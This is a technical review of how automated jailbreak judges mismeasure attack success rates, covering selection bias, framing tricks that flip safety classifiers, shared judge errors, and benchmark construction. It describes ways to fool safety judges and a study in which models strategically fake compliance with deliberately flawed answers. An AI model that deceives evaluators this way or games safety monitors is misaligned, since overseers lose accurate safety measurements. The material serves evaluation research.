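StrongREJECT flagged every answer in the balanced subset as harmful, and half of them are, so its yes-or-no verdicts would be exactly 50% accurate there however good a judge it is. Any other judge that flagged the same answers would get the same score. An accuracy near 50% therefore means that a judge adds little to StrongREJECT's verdicts, not that it is guessing.

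Filtering by one judge changes another judge's error rates only if the two tend to be wrong, or right, about the same answers. If the HarmBench classifier's errors were unrelated to StrongREJECT's, the recall of 97% and false positive rate of 16% from Gao's test should carry over to the flagged answers. The classifier would then score about 91% on the balanced subset. The actual 59% must have some other explanation, and there are at least three candidates:

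- the two judges make many of the same mistakes;
- these attacks and target models produce answers that the classifier finds harder;
- the people in the two studies used different standards for what counts as harmful.

The paper favours the second explanation, but its data can't distinguish it from the first, because that would require labels for unflagged answers from the same attacks. The test set from Huang and colleagues has an intermediate filter, which excludes refusals but doesn't require a judge's flag. The HarmBench judge agreed with people on about 80% of those answers. Agreement therefore falls from 90% to 80% to 59% as the filter gets stricter, as a selection effect would produce, although the three sets also differ in their answers and labelling rules.

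### A narrow band of scores

Selection also lowers a judge's measured performance through range restriction, the loss of measured discrimination when the cases in a sample are too similar. The easiest answers for a judge to tell apart are a flat refusal and a page of detailed instructions. Once a filter has removed the refusals, AUROC depends on pairs of answers that look more alike.

The same thing happens with models that predict illness. AUROC depends on the mix of cases, according to *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*. In a simulation from *Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models*, AUROC fell from 0.795 to 0.770 as the spread of predicted risks narrowed.

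A strict filter can greatly reduce a judge's measured AUROC. Suppose that a judge's scores follow bell curves of equal width, with the curve for harmful answers centred two standard deviations above the one for harmless answers. The judge's AUROC on all answers is 0.92. If researchers keep only the answers that the judge scores at least 1.5 standard deviations above the harmless average, they keep 69% of the harmful answers and 7% of the harmless ones. The judge's AUROC on the remaining answers is 0.76.

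For a weaker judge, with curves one standard deviation apart and a cut one standard deviation above the harmless average, AUROC falls from 0.76 to 0.64, which is also JailJudge's best result. But the researchers filtered by StrongREJECT's scores, which JailJudge's scores presumably don't follow exactly, so JailJudge should have lost less AUROC than a judge filtered by its own scores. In this simple model, range restriction alone wouldn't lower a good judge's AUROC to 0.5, which suggests that JailJudge also had real trouble with these answers.

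### What the result means for a reported success rate

The study casts doubt on ASRs reported from StrongREJECT, because only flagged answers count towards an ASR. In this dataset, around four in five flagged answers were harmless by a fairly lenient standard, and none of the other judges could reliably pick out the harmful ones. Confirming the flags with a second judge would therefore have added little. High agreement with human labels on a broad sample doesn't rule out this problem, because much of that agreement comes from refusals, which don't count towards an ASR.

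The study doesn't show that judges perform at chance on an ordinary mix of answers. That limit is an inference from the study's design, and the paper concludes more broadly that judges do no better than a coin flip on average under the conditions of jailbreak research. The study has no labels for unflagged answers, so it can't measure any judge's recall or its accuracy on an ordinary mix. It also leaves out answers that the HarmBench classifier would flag but StrongREJECT wouldn't, which a study using the HarmBench classifier alone would count as successes.

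Judge errors matter most for attacks that try many times. In the case that *A Coin Flip for Safety* highlights, Best-of-N had the highest ASR of any attack before correction and the lowest after the researchers multiplied each ASR by the judge's precision. They found that a single flag on a Best-of-N answer is very weak evidence that the target model gave real help. They recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

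Collecting more flagged answers per request helps less if the judge's errors cluster by request. At a precision of 22%, five independent flags on a request give a 71% chance that at least one is right. If each request's flags are instead all right or all wrong, the chance stays at 22% however many there are. The paper's data show some benefit from collecting more, so real errors seem to fall between these extremes. Somebody still has to read the flagged answers to find out which requests actually produced a harmful one.

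The researchers also followed several attacks through their search for a working prompt, and people didn't rate the later answers as clearly more harmful than the early ones. The researchers suggest in an appendix that this may be partly because the filter had already removed many of the refusals.

The average harmfulness of flagged answers can stay the same while the total number of harmful answers changes a lot. For example, if StrongREJECT flags 2 of every 100 answers early in the search and 40 of every 100 later, and 22% of the flagged answers are harmful at both stages, the attack goes from less than one harmful answer per 100 tries to about nine, even though the average flagged answer is no worse.

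### Labelling answers from every score band

Researchers can check answers below the judge's threshold without labelling every answer. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a study of jailbreaks that use images, one person labelled 250 answers drawn from all levels of the judge's score. The researchers took extra answers from the two bands on either side of the 0.5 threshold, where a small change in the score changes the verdict. They weighted the labels by the number of answers in each band to estimate what the attack success rate (ASR) would have been if a person had judged every answer.

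The human labeller agreed with the judge on 80% of the sample, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59. Agreement on all the answers was probably higher, because the sample overrepresented borderline cases. Using human labels would have changed the ASR in the four experimental conditions by 1.6 to 7.2 percentage points. The ASR would have risen in some conditions and fallen in others, but none of these changes reversed the study's main comparisons. These estimates are rough because they come from one labeller and only about 60 labels per condition.

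Recall is harder to estimate in this way. In the example with judges A and B, suppose people also label a random 82 of the 820 answers that A didn't flag, so that each one represents ten. On average, the sample will contain one of A's ten missed answers, which gives the correct recall of 90%. But a sample with none would give an estimate of 100%, and a sample with two would give 82%. Medical statisticians have the same difficulty with tests that miss few cases. Sampling more answers from just below the threshold should help if most of the misses are there.

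### When judges agree with each other

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tests whether researchers can trust a verdict when several judges share it. It uses a concordance score, defined as 1 − H(p), where p is the share of judges that call an answer harmful and H is the binary entropy, a measure of how evenly they split. With four judges, a unanimous verdict of either harmful or harmless scores 1, a three-to-one split scores 0.19 and an even split scores 0.

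The researchers averaged this score over the answers to each of the 100 requests and compared it with the judges' accuracy. High agreement among the judges didn't reliably go with high accuracy. On several requests, the judges were almost unanimous yet consistently disagreed with the human labels.

The filter probably makes agreement between judges look less informative than it usually is. In the invented example, judges A and B give the same verdict on 954 of the 1,000 answers and are right on 92% of those. Among the 180 answers that A flagged, they agree on 150 and are right on only 53% of those, because the filter removes the hundreds of harmless answers that both judges correctly passed and keeps every harmless answer that A wrongly flagged.

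Shared errors also show up in other work on automated judges, outside jailbreaking. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine language models on about 1,000 items with known labels. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The paper summarizes this as an effective number of judges:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

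Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.39, the panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges comparing pairs of answers are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, even when all ten agree. Using models from different families or varying the style of the instructions didn't remove the shared errors. Neither study shows how often jailbreak judges share mistakes, but both make it less surprising that they do.

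### Benchmarks selected by how judges performed

The researchers also used their labels to build two datasets, both again selected by judge performance. ReliableBench keeps the 41 of the 100 requests on which judges did best. Average judge accuracy is 70% on these requests, compared with 57% on the full set according to the text, or 53% according to a figure caption.

Some of that gain is probably due to chance. The balanced subset has only about 27 answers per request, so if the researchers ranked requests on that subset, the rankings would be noisy. Even if every request were equally easy to judge, picking the 41 requests with the highest measured accuracy would raise the measured accuracy by roughly five to nine points. The paper shows that the chosen requests are also easier to judge across different attacks and target models, but a proper test would use answers that were not used to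 choose the requests.

A request can also look easy to judge because most of its flagged answers are harmful. A judge that flags nearly everything will look accurate on that request, and ranking by accuracy will favour it. The researchers balanced harmful and harmless answers within each combination of attack and target model, but this doesn't guarantee the same balance within each request. The paper warns that evaluations may already be biased towards kinds of harm that judges recognize easily. Replacing the full set with ReliableBench would build that bias in, although ReliableBench could still be useful for comparing attacks on its 41 requests.

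JudgeStressTest does the opposite. It contains 971 answers on which at most one judge matched the human label. If these answers came from the 2,746 in the balanced subset and the four judges in the table above erred independently, we would expect about 660. The excess suggests that these judges make some of the same mistakes.

A further test supports this. The researchers tested each judge on hard answers selected using the other three, so that its own errors couldn't affect the selection. On answers that the other three all got wrong, Llama Guard 3 was right 17% of the time, JailJudge 18%, AegisGuard 23% and the HarmBench classifier 30%. If the judges' errors had been independent, their accuracy would have been between 51% and 59%.

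In the finished dataset, the four judges used for selection can't average more than 25% accuracy, because at most one of them is right on each answer. That limit doesn't apply to a new judge, but a high score wouldn't prove that the new judge was good. A judge that reversed the majority verdict of the original four would get every answer right here and do badly on almost any other dataset.

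## Controlled tests: changing the wording while the harm stays the same

A judge can agree with people for the wrong reason. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) gives the example of a labelled dataset in which 80% of the safe answers contain an apology. A judge that only looked for apologies would have a high agreement rate on that set without assessing harm.

In a controlled test, researchers take answers that a judge correctly calls harmful, change the style or add harmless framing, and have the judge score them again. The harm is the same in both versions, so a changed verdict must come from the wording or from randomness in the judge. The flip rate is the share of correct verdicts that reverse.

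The error in a published attack success rate (ASR) depends on both the judge's flip rate and how often target models write in the style that causes the flips. If an opening refusal reverses 20% of a judge's correct verdicts, but only 10% of harmful answers open that way, the judge loses 2% of its correct flags. The studies below measure the flip rate but not how often the style occurs.

The test also starts from a selected sample, because it includes only harmful answers that the judge caught the first time. A noisy judge will reverse some of those correct verdicts on a second reading even if the answer hasn't changed, which is regression to the mean again. And because the sample leaves out harmful answers that the judge missed, the flip rate can't measure how often rewording helps the judge.

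### Harmless text around an unchanged answer

Gao ran this test on the four judges whose agreement with human labels is reported earlier. Gao kept the harmful text identical and added one of four framings: a refusal, friendly small talk, an educational purpose or a fictional setting.

| Judge | Correct verdicts tested | Reversed by the refusal | Reversed by at least one framing |
|---|---|---|---|
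| HarmBench classifier | about 260 | 0.4% | 3.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted | 175 | 39% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 47 | 83% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 16 | 88% | 100% |

The last column counts a verdict as reversed if any of four tries reversed it, and two of the samples are very small. All 16 of Qwen2.5-3B's verdicts were reversed, but with so few, the true rate could be as low as about 79%. Those 16 were the only harmful answers it caught out of about 270, so they may not be typical.

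Reversals like these lower the measured ASR, but they lower it least for Qwen2.5-3B, the judge with the highest flip rate. If every harmful answer opened with the refusal, and the judges' false positives stayed the same, Qwen2.5-3B's ASR would fall by only about two points, because it started at 3%. Phi-3.5-mini's would fall from 36% to about 25%.

Two human annotators independently checked a random sample of 80 reversed answers for harm. They agreed on 75, and after a review of the other five, all 80 still counted as harmful. In two of the disputed cases, the refusal at the start of the answer had misled one annotator too.

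The HarmBench classifier resisted the framings, but an attack that used the classifier's open weights to search for misleading text reversed 21 of 30 confident, correct verdicts.

In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with eight judges, nine kinds of added text and 600 answers from JailbreakBench, half harmful and half refusals. They also had most of the judges score the unaltered answers three times to measure how often a verdict changed by chance.

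Adding a refusal followed by a short transition to harmful answers reversed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts, although its verdicts were inconsistent on only 0.5% of unaltered answers. The same addition reversed 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts. Llama Guard 4 was more sensitive to an educational framing, which reversed 12.3% of its verdicts. For gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a safety classifier from OpenAI, no wording change reversed more than 1.2% of verdicts, which is below its rate of chance disagreement.

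Additions that only changed the tone, such as disclaimers and moral reflections, had much less effect. They reversed about 2% of verdicts from GPT-4o-mini and Llama Guard 4, and at most 0.6% of those from the other language-model judges.

When Zhou and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts from GPT-4o-mini, its flip rate fell only from 19.9% to 18.2%. Giving it shorter instructions to ignore tone and framing helped far more, cutting the rate to 1.7%. The original instructions had already included a warning that a refusal followed by harmful detail counts as unsafe, so it's hard to tell which instructions will work without testing them.

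This suggests that Gao's 57% to 100% reflects small models with untuned instructions more than prompted judges in general. The two studies also used different answers, so the comparison is loose.

The reversals could also distort comparisons between target models. Opening with a refusal reversed GPT-4o-mini's verdict on 39% of the harmful answers from Vicuna-13B and 26% of those from Llama 2 7B, but only 8% of those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If all four models opened their harmful answers with a refusal, the judge would understate Vicuna's ASR the most.

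Some additions instead made judges flag more answers. A moralizing comment after the answer led Llama Guard 4 to flag 16 harmful answers it had missed, without losing any correct flags, which would raise the ASR towards its true value. Additions to refusals could also raise the ASR wrongly. A compliant-sounding opening made a judge based on refusal phrases flag all 287 refusals it had previously passed. No addition made any language-model judge newly flag more than 2.3% of refusals.

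Human annotators confirmed that 90 of 100 sampled reversals were judge errors. The other ten were responses that the benchmark had wrongly labeled as refusals, although they contained usable harmful content.

### Stories and apologies

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 human-labelled answers in full, half of them harmful, as bullet points, as news or as a story. New human labels for the rewritten versions matched the old ones at least 99% of the time. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) that each judge's published error rates imply. The true rate is 50% throughout.

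| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 55% | 51% | 48% | 39% |
| ShieldGemma | 30% | 31% | 28% | 17% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 54% | 55% | 56% | 58% |
| WildGuard | 55% | 54% | 54% | 47% |

Rewriting the answers as stories lowered the ASR for three judges and raised it slightly for Llama Guard 3. The HarmBench classifier missed 12% of the harmful answers in their original form and 36% as stories. ShieldGemma's miss rate rose from 50% to 70%, and WildGuard's from 2% to 12%. Each judge scored only 50 harmful answers, so each answer accounts for two percentage points. Rewriting is also a less clean test than adding text, because a story may make the instructions less clear in a way that a yes-or-no human label doesn't capture.

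*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* found a similar pattern when it tested an attack that wraps the request in fiction. The trained classifier from the 2023 study of decoding settings counted none of 150 cases as successful, while a language model using StrongREJECT's instructions counted 37%. Nobody labelled those answers, so the classifier may have missed harm in the fiction, or the other judge may have counted too many answers as successful.

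Eiras and colleagues also appended long harmless passages to the answers. WildGuard then flagged nothing, for an ASR of zero, while ShieldGemma's miss rate fell from 50% to 28%. The same change can therefore make one judge miss more harmful answers and another miss fewer, so a correction worked out for one judge may make another worse.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant studied judges that compare two answers and pick the safer one. They paired each answer with a copy that began with an apology, so the right verdict was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo favoured the apologetic copy by a net 97 percentage points. Command R, a model from Cohere, favoured the plain copy by 49 points, and the larger Command R Plus had almost no preference.

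The effect was much smaller in a realistic comparison between answers from different models. Adding an apology to only one model's answers shifted that model's win rate by at most 15 points. This makes sense because answers from different models also differ in content, whereas the otherwise identical answers differed only in the apology.

These comparisons don't produce an ASR. A judge that treats apologies as a sign of safety would presumably lower the ASR of a model that apologizes before complying, while Command R as the judge might raise it.

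Larger judges generally agreed with people more often but weren't consistently less sensitive to such cues. A panel of three judges, chosen partly because their biases offset each other, did better than the other panels but was still sensitive to apologies.

### Rewording the judge's instructions

The reverse experiment keeps the answers fixed and rewords the judge's instructions. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of the instructions for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, all with the same definition of harm. The judge used each version to score six models' answers to 400 HarmBench requests.

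For DeepSeek V3, the share of answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and it differed by up to 20 points between versions of the instructions that varied only in surface wording. GPT-4.1's rate moved by only about two points. Changing the instructions can therefore raise or lower an ASR, and without human labels Zhang couldn't say which version was closest to the truth.

Most of the instability came from requests to reproduce copyrighted text, where the rate varied by 39.6 points. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points. Copyright requests make up a quarter of the set, so they alone could move the overall rate by about ten points. The 24-point range therefore probably overstates the problem for benchmarks that leave copyright out or, like HarmBench, check it with a separate program.

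### Answers that sound harmful but don't help

Harmless framing mostly makes judges miss harm. Judges make the opposite error when they count an answer as a successful jailbreak even though it only sounds harmful and gives the attacker nothing useful. This error raises the attack success rate (ASR).

This error can be large for an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, the attack's ASR across three target models was 96% when judged by refusal phrases, 63% by the trained classifier and 3% by a language model using StrongREJECT's instructions. Many of the supposed successes on Vicuna-7B were the translated-back requests described earlier.

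Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, were among the first to study this error systematically. They argued that many reported jailbreaks were hallucinations: invented facts, code that didn't run, or text that drifted off topic. Their system starts with the responses that the HarmBench classifier flags and removes those that fail further checks. Depending on the request, it measures coherence, runs the code or compares the answer with reference material from experts.

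Human experts reviewed 200 answers and found 90 of them harmful. The HarmBench classifier flagged 70 of the 90, along with 40 harmless ones, for a precision of 64%. The extra checks removed 29 of the 40 false positives and two correct flags, which raised precision to 86%. The ASR on this sample would fall from 55% to about 40%, against a true rate of 45%. The stricter system's ASR is too low because it can't recover any harmful answer that the classifier missed.

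Part of the gap in precision may come from different definitions of success. The HarmBench classifier is designed to count clumsy attempts as successes, while Mei and colleagues wanted to count only answers that could cause real harm. In addition, half of the 200 answers came from their own dataset, which they designed around cases that other judges get wrong.

Newer judges do better on ordinary useless answers, as JADES did in Mu's comparison, but answers that a capable model has deliberately made wrong are harder for them to judge.

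In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) tested more than 80 models on harmful requests. They first gave each model an explicit choice between refusing, complying, and pretending to comply by giving a deliberately flawed answer. Many models often chose to pretend, though GPT-5 and Kimi-K2 almost never did. The tendency varied widely, even between models from the same company.

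The researchers then instructed the models to write fakes, removed any refusals, and gave the rest to eight judges, including the HarmBench classifier and StrongREJECT running on GPT-5-mini. The fakes misled all eight to some extent, and more capable models generally wrote more convincing ones. The original Llama Guard did best, which the researchers attribute to it flagging very little.

A fake counts as a successful jailbreak even though the target model withheld the dangerous information, so fakes raise the measured ASR. The size of the increase is unknown, because the fakes shown to the judges were written on request, and the first experiment had suggested faking to the models. Checking judges against ordinary human labels may not expose the problem. A labeller without expert knowledge can't tell a working chemical recipe from an invented one, and the people who labelled the flagged answers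 in *A Coin Flip for Safety* ignored accuracy by design.

A model's internal activations may help identify fakes. Panfilov and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on activations recorded while a model stated facts honestly or dishonestly. The probes flagged more than 99% of the fakes from three open models with 32 billion parameters, and fewer than 5% of answers to harmless questions.

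That second figure doesn't show whether probes would wrongly flag real harmful answers as fakes. A better test used arithmetic problems rewritten with harmful themes, so researchers could check whether an answer was deliberately wrong. The probe reached an F1 of 96% on QwQ-32B but only 14% on the smaller Qwen3-8B. Probes also need access to a model's internals, which outside researchers don't have for most commercial systems.

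### A harmful request and a successful attack are different things

Some safety systems score the prompt before the target model responds. Researchers usually validate these scores by checking that they separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked whether such a score also predicts which attacks will work.

In one study, researchers calculated a score from a model's attention, the part of its internal processing that controls how strongly words influence one another, and trained the score to recognize harmful prompts. They then took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and wrote a plain and a jailbroken version of each. Llama-3.1-8B answered every version, and Llama Guard 3 judged the answers.

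| Measure | Plain requests | Jailbroken requests |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, harmful against harmless requests | 0.936 | 0.803 |
| Harmful requests that got a harmful answer | 5 of 100 | 27 of 100 |
| AUROC, successful against failed attacks | 0.128 | 0.220 |

The score separated harmful requests from harmless ones fairly well, even after jailbreaking. But among the harmful requests, it usually ranked successful jailbreaks below failed ones. Range restriction can't explain this, since it pulls AUROC towards 0.5, not below it.

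Harmfulness is a property of the request, whereas success also depends on the target model, how it samples its answer, and the judge. A perfect yes-or-no measure of harmfulness would give all 100 harmful requests the same score, so its AUROC for success among them would be exactly 0.5. A real score varies, partly with how recognizable the harm is. If the target model relies on similar cues to decide when to refuse, the most recognizable requests will get the highest scores and the most refusals. Wording that disguises the harm well would then lower the score and raise the chance of success. Luo and colleagues offer a related explanation as a hypothesis.

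Because the ranking is reversed, a filter based on the score blocked jailbreaks that would have failed more often than ones that would have succeeded. With a threshold meant to block 5% of harmless prompts, it blocked 31 of the 73 jailbroken harmful requests that would have failed anyway but only 4 of the 27 that would have succeeded.

Whether this raises or lowers the ASR depends on the denominator. Across all 100 requests, the ASR fell from 27% to 23%. Among the 65 requests the filter admitted, 23 succeeded, so the ASR rose from 27% to 35%. With a looser threshold, meant to block 10% of harmless prompts, 19 of the 33 admitted requests succeeded, or 58%. The filter still prevented some harm, and at the stricter threshold it stopped about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as random blocking would have. But a study that reported only the ASR among admitted requests would make the filter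 look harmful.

The model's internals did contain information about success. The researchers trained a new score on the same features, using attack outcomes as labels. It predicted success with an AUROC of 0.930 on jailbroken harmful requests, 0.875 on types of jailbreak left out of training, and 0.725 on a separate collection of jailbreaks. The original score failed to predict success because its training labels described the requests, not the results.

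The size of the reversal is uncertain because it rests on 27 successes identified by an automated judge. A second judge counted only 14, although the AUROC stayed at 0.220. Results also varied by target model. On a Qwen model with ten successes, the score's AUROC was 0.163. On a Mistral model, a score computed from the model's own attention had an AUROC of 0.470. Jailbreaking made little difference there because the model already complied with 68% of the plain harmful requests.

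The researchers also tried seven stronger attacks on Llama. Pooling these with the tests on different target models gave an AUROC of 0.313 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.42). Because the tests heavily reused the same requests, the researchers estimate that the pooled tests provide only as much evidence as about 2.5 independent experiments.

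## Records of benchmark construction: prompts and attacks chosen by judged outcomes

Developers of jailbreak benchmarks choose the base requests and attacks before they test any model, often using a judge's verdicts on earlier answers. Two benchmarks from 2026 document these choices in enough detail to check. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* selected requests based on the verdicts their answers received. The research nonprofit FAR.AI searches through many attacks and counts one only if it works on most of the requests in a field such as chemistry.

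### From 12,000 requests to 264

The MLCommons developers started with about 12,000 public prompts from the consortium's existing safety benchmark. They sent these to 12 models and ran the benchmark's own judge on the answers. Then they narrowed the list separately for each of 11 hazards, such as violent crime or privacy:

1. They kept the prompts for which the judge called at least two of the 12 answers unsafe.
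2. They ranked those prompts by how many answers the judge called safe, and kept the top 75.
3. Two people picked 24 of the 75, preferring short, direct requests with a clearly hazardous aim that different attacks could easily transform.

The first step is meant to show that a request can draw a harmful answer from more than one model. The second favours requests that most models handle safely, because an attack can only make a difference where a model would otherwise respond safely.

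Because every verdict is either safe or unsafe, the two steps together rank prompts with exactly two unsafe verdicts highest. If a hazard had at least 75 such prompts, all its candidates had exactly two unsafe verdicts.

A judge can easily produce two unsafe verdicts by mistake. Take a prompt that drew no unsafe answer from any of the 12 models. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of safe answers and its errors are independent, the chance of at least two flags is

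1 − 0.95^12 − 12 × 0.05 × 0.95^11

or about 12%. At a false positive rate of 1% the chance is only 0.6%.

The ranking can then move these prompts to the top. For example, a hazard might have 1,000 prompts, of which 100 each draw four unsafe answers and 900 draw none. If the judge catches every unsafe answer and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones, about 89 of the 900 prompts get exactly two flags. These rank above the 100 dangerous prompts, which each get at least four, so all 75 places go to prompts that never drew an unsafe answer. In practice, some dangerous prompts would draw only two unsafe answers and take some of the places.

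Occasional false flags do limited damage, because a request that every model refuses is still a reasonable test of a jailbreak. Repeated errors are more worrying, because a request that passes the screen due to such an error will probably keep drawing false flags in the finished benchmark. The human reviewers might not notice, since their criteria concern the wording of the request.

Every request that passed the screen had an unsafe rate of at least two in 12 (16.7%). When the developers later sent the 264 chosen requests unaltered to the eight models under test, the judge flagged 11.08% of the answers. For violent crime, it flagged three of 192 answers (1.56%). Either regression to the mean or the tested models being safer than those used in the screen would produce a fall like this.

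### Attack settings chosen by success rate

For each attack, the developers tried a range of documented settings on about 15 requests kept out of the benchmark. They ran these trials on three models, had both people and language models judge the answers, and chose the settings with the highest ASR.

Keeping the trial requests separate matters because the trials were small. Fifteen requests on three models give 45 answers if each is sampled once. With a true ASR of 40%, chance alone typically shifts the measured rate by about seven points, so the winning setting probably looked better than it was. Testing it on new requests removes that bias. It doesn't remove any consistent judge error, though the human assessors offer some protection against that.

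The benchmark's ASR for an attack therefore reflects a strong setting rather than a typical one. The difference can be large, as Maple and colleagues found with their cipher attack.

The developers used one of the tested models, Qwen2.5-7B, to build the benchmark. It was one of the three models they used to choose attack settings, and they also used it to help generate the prompts for one attack. They noticed the overlap in prompt generation only after the run. They kept both the model and the attack, and warn that their results may overstate how much attacks weaken this model. They calculate that leaving out the affected attack would lower Qwen's unsafe rate under attack by at most (100 − R)/10 percentage points, where R is the measured rate in percent, and wouldn't change its grade. That limit doesn't account for the settings of the other ten attacks, which the developers chose partly because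 they worked on Qwen.

The developers ran 12 attacks but left one out of the results after finding a limitation in the judge that affected it. As with ReliableBench, the remaining cases are easier to judge than the full set.

### How often the judge matched people

The benchmark's labelling standard scores each answer from 0 to 2 on two measures. Legitimization measures whether the answer treats the harmful act as acceptable, and enablement measures whether it gives information that helps someone carry out the act. For most hazards, an answer is a violation if either score is 2. An answer that complies as if the request were routine can therefore be a violation even if it gives little practical help.

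People labelled 859 answers from 15 requests, ten attacks and 12 models. Nine people rated the same 40 answers, and one reviewer labelled the other 819. On the 40 shared answers, the reliability of the labels was 0.88 for the final verdict but only 0.54 for legitimization and 0.63 for enablement.

People can agree more often on the verdict than on the scores for each part because the rule ignores some differences. If one person scores an answer 2 for legitimization and 1 for enablement, and another scores it 1 and 2, they disagree on both parts but both call it a violation.

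The judge's error rates given earlier come from these labels. It missed 16.4% of violating answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. The developers tuned the judge to miss few violations, which tends to produce more false flags. For version 0.5 of the benchmark, MLCommons reported that the judge missed 17.1% of violating answers and wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe ones, and listed lower error rates as a goal for version 1.0. The two versions used different answers, so the judge hasn't necessarily become worse, but the figures show little sign of the planned improvement.

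The new figures may slightly overstate the judge's reliability. The developers used the 859 labels to choose among candidate judges, so the winner's curse applies here too. The labels also include no examples from two attacks that the developers added later.

The developers say the error rates are high because the material is hard for both people and language models to assess. The reliability of 0.88 fits this explanation poorly, because it means nine people mostly reached the same verdicts. But 40 answers is a small sample, and the labels on the other 819 depend on one person's judgement.

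### Measured rates below the judge's false positive rate

Across the eight models, the judge rated 11.08% of answers unsafe when the developers sent the plain requests and 18.65% when they applied the attacks. The developers call this difference of 7.57 percentage points the resilience gap.

These rates are too low to be consistent with the judge's reported errors. By the ASR identity, those errors would give even a perfectly safe model a rate of 37.9%. The developers don't mention this mismatch, but it follows from their own figures. The answers used for calibration must have been harder to judge than those in the benchmark.

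By the same arithmetic, if the judge flags violating answers at least as often as safe ones, its real false positive rate can't exceed about 19% on the attacked answers or 11% on the plain ones. For the least effective category of attacks, the limit is the measured unsafe rate of 12.0%.

Refusals may explain the discrepancy. Combining 15 requests, ten attacks and 12 models would give 1,800 answers, more than twice the number that people labelled. If the labelled answers included relatively few refusals, the judge would have a higher false positive rate on them than on the whole benchmark. Suppose the judge never flags a plain refusal and wrongly flags 37.9% of other safe answers. If half the safe answers in the benchmark are refusals, its overall false positive rate is 19%.

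With a recall of 83.6%, the measured 18.65% is compatible with any true rate from zero to about 22%, because a ceiling doesn't determine how many of the flags are wrong.

This uncertainty also affects the comparison between hazards:

| Hazard | Unsafe, plain requests | Unsafe, under attack | Resilience gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
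| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All 11 hazards | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

When requests are attacked, the share of answers judged unsafe falls between 14.78% and 22.66% for all 11 hazards, a much narrower range than for plain requests. The developers suggest that attacks disguise a request so that models no longer recognize it, which raises the unsafe rate most for hazards where models normally refuse most often. But the rates would also converge if the judge wrongly flagged a similar share of answers to attacked requests for every hazard. Deciding between these explanations would require human labels on the benchmark's answers.

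### What relative grading can absorb

The developers say that readers shouldn't treat the absolute unsafe rates as precise, but that the judge was stable enough for relative grades. They grade a system by dividing its unsafe rate by the reference system's. A ratio of 0.5 or less is "very good", up to 1.5 is "good", below 3 is "fair", and 3 or more is "poor".

The developers warn about uneven errors across systems, but dividing one system's violation rate by another's can distort the comparison even if the judge's error rates are the same for every system. If the judge misses 16.4% of every system's violations and never flags a safe answer, the misses cancel and the ratio is exactly right. False flags, however, add a similar amount to both rates and pull the ratio towards 1.

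Suppose the reference system gives unsafe answers 5% of the time and a second system 20% of the time, a true ratio of 4. If the judge has a recall of 83.6% and a false positive rate of 10%, the measured rates are 13.7% and 24.7%. The ratio falls to 1.8, and the second system's grade improves from "poor" to "fair". A third system that never gives an unsafe answer would have a measured rate of 10% and a ratio of 0.73, so its grade would only be "good". The top grade, "excellent", requires a measured unsafe rate of 0.1% or less, which would be practically out of reach with this judge however safe the system was.

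In this example the systems are still ranked in the correct order, so the developers' defence holds for rankings, but it is weaker for the grades.

### Models that look safer under attack

Three of the eight models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had lower unsafe rates under attack than on the plain requests. The gap between the two rates averaged about 21 points for the three smallest models and 7.57 points overall, so the five larger models must have averaged close to zero.

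The developers say that the current results don't distinguish between three possible explanations for the negative gaps. A model may have failed to understand the transformed request, it may have recognized the attack and refused because of it, or the judge may have failed to read encoded answers.

The way requests were selected may also explain why the measured unsafe rate can fall under attack. The screen kept requests if the judge had flagged the answers to their plain versions, including any answers it consistently misread as unsafe. An attack changes the form of the answer and may remove whatever misled the judge, so the measured unsafe rate would fall even though the model was no safer. Sexual content is the only hazard with a negative gap overall, and it also has the highest unsafe rate on plain requests, as this explanation would predict. This is weak evidence, because a hazard with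 a high starting rate also has less room to rise.

Checking this would take fairly little work, because the judge flagged only about 234 of the eight models' 2,112 answers to the plain requests. If people read those 234 and found many of them safe, false flags would account for part of the negative gaps.

### Counting an attack only if it works on most requests

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe FAR.AI's tests of commercial models in June and July 2026. The tests cover five fields in which misuse could be especially dangerous: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. The team prepared 1,500 attacks by combining known techniques. It drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together the other 500.

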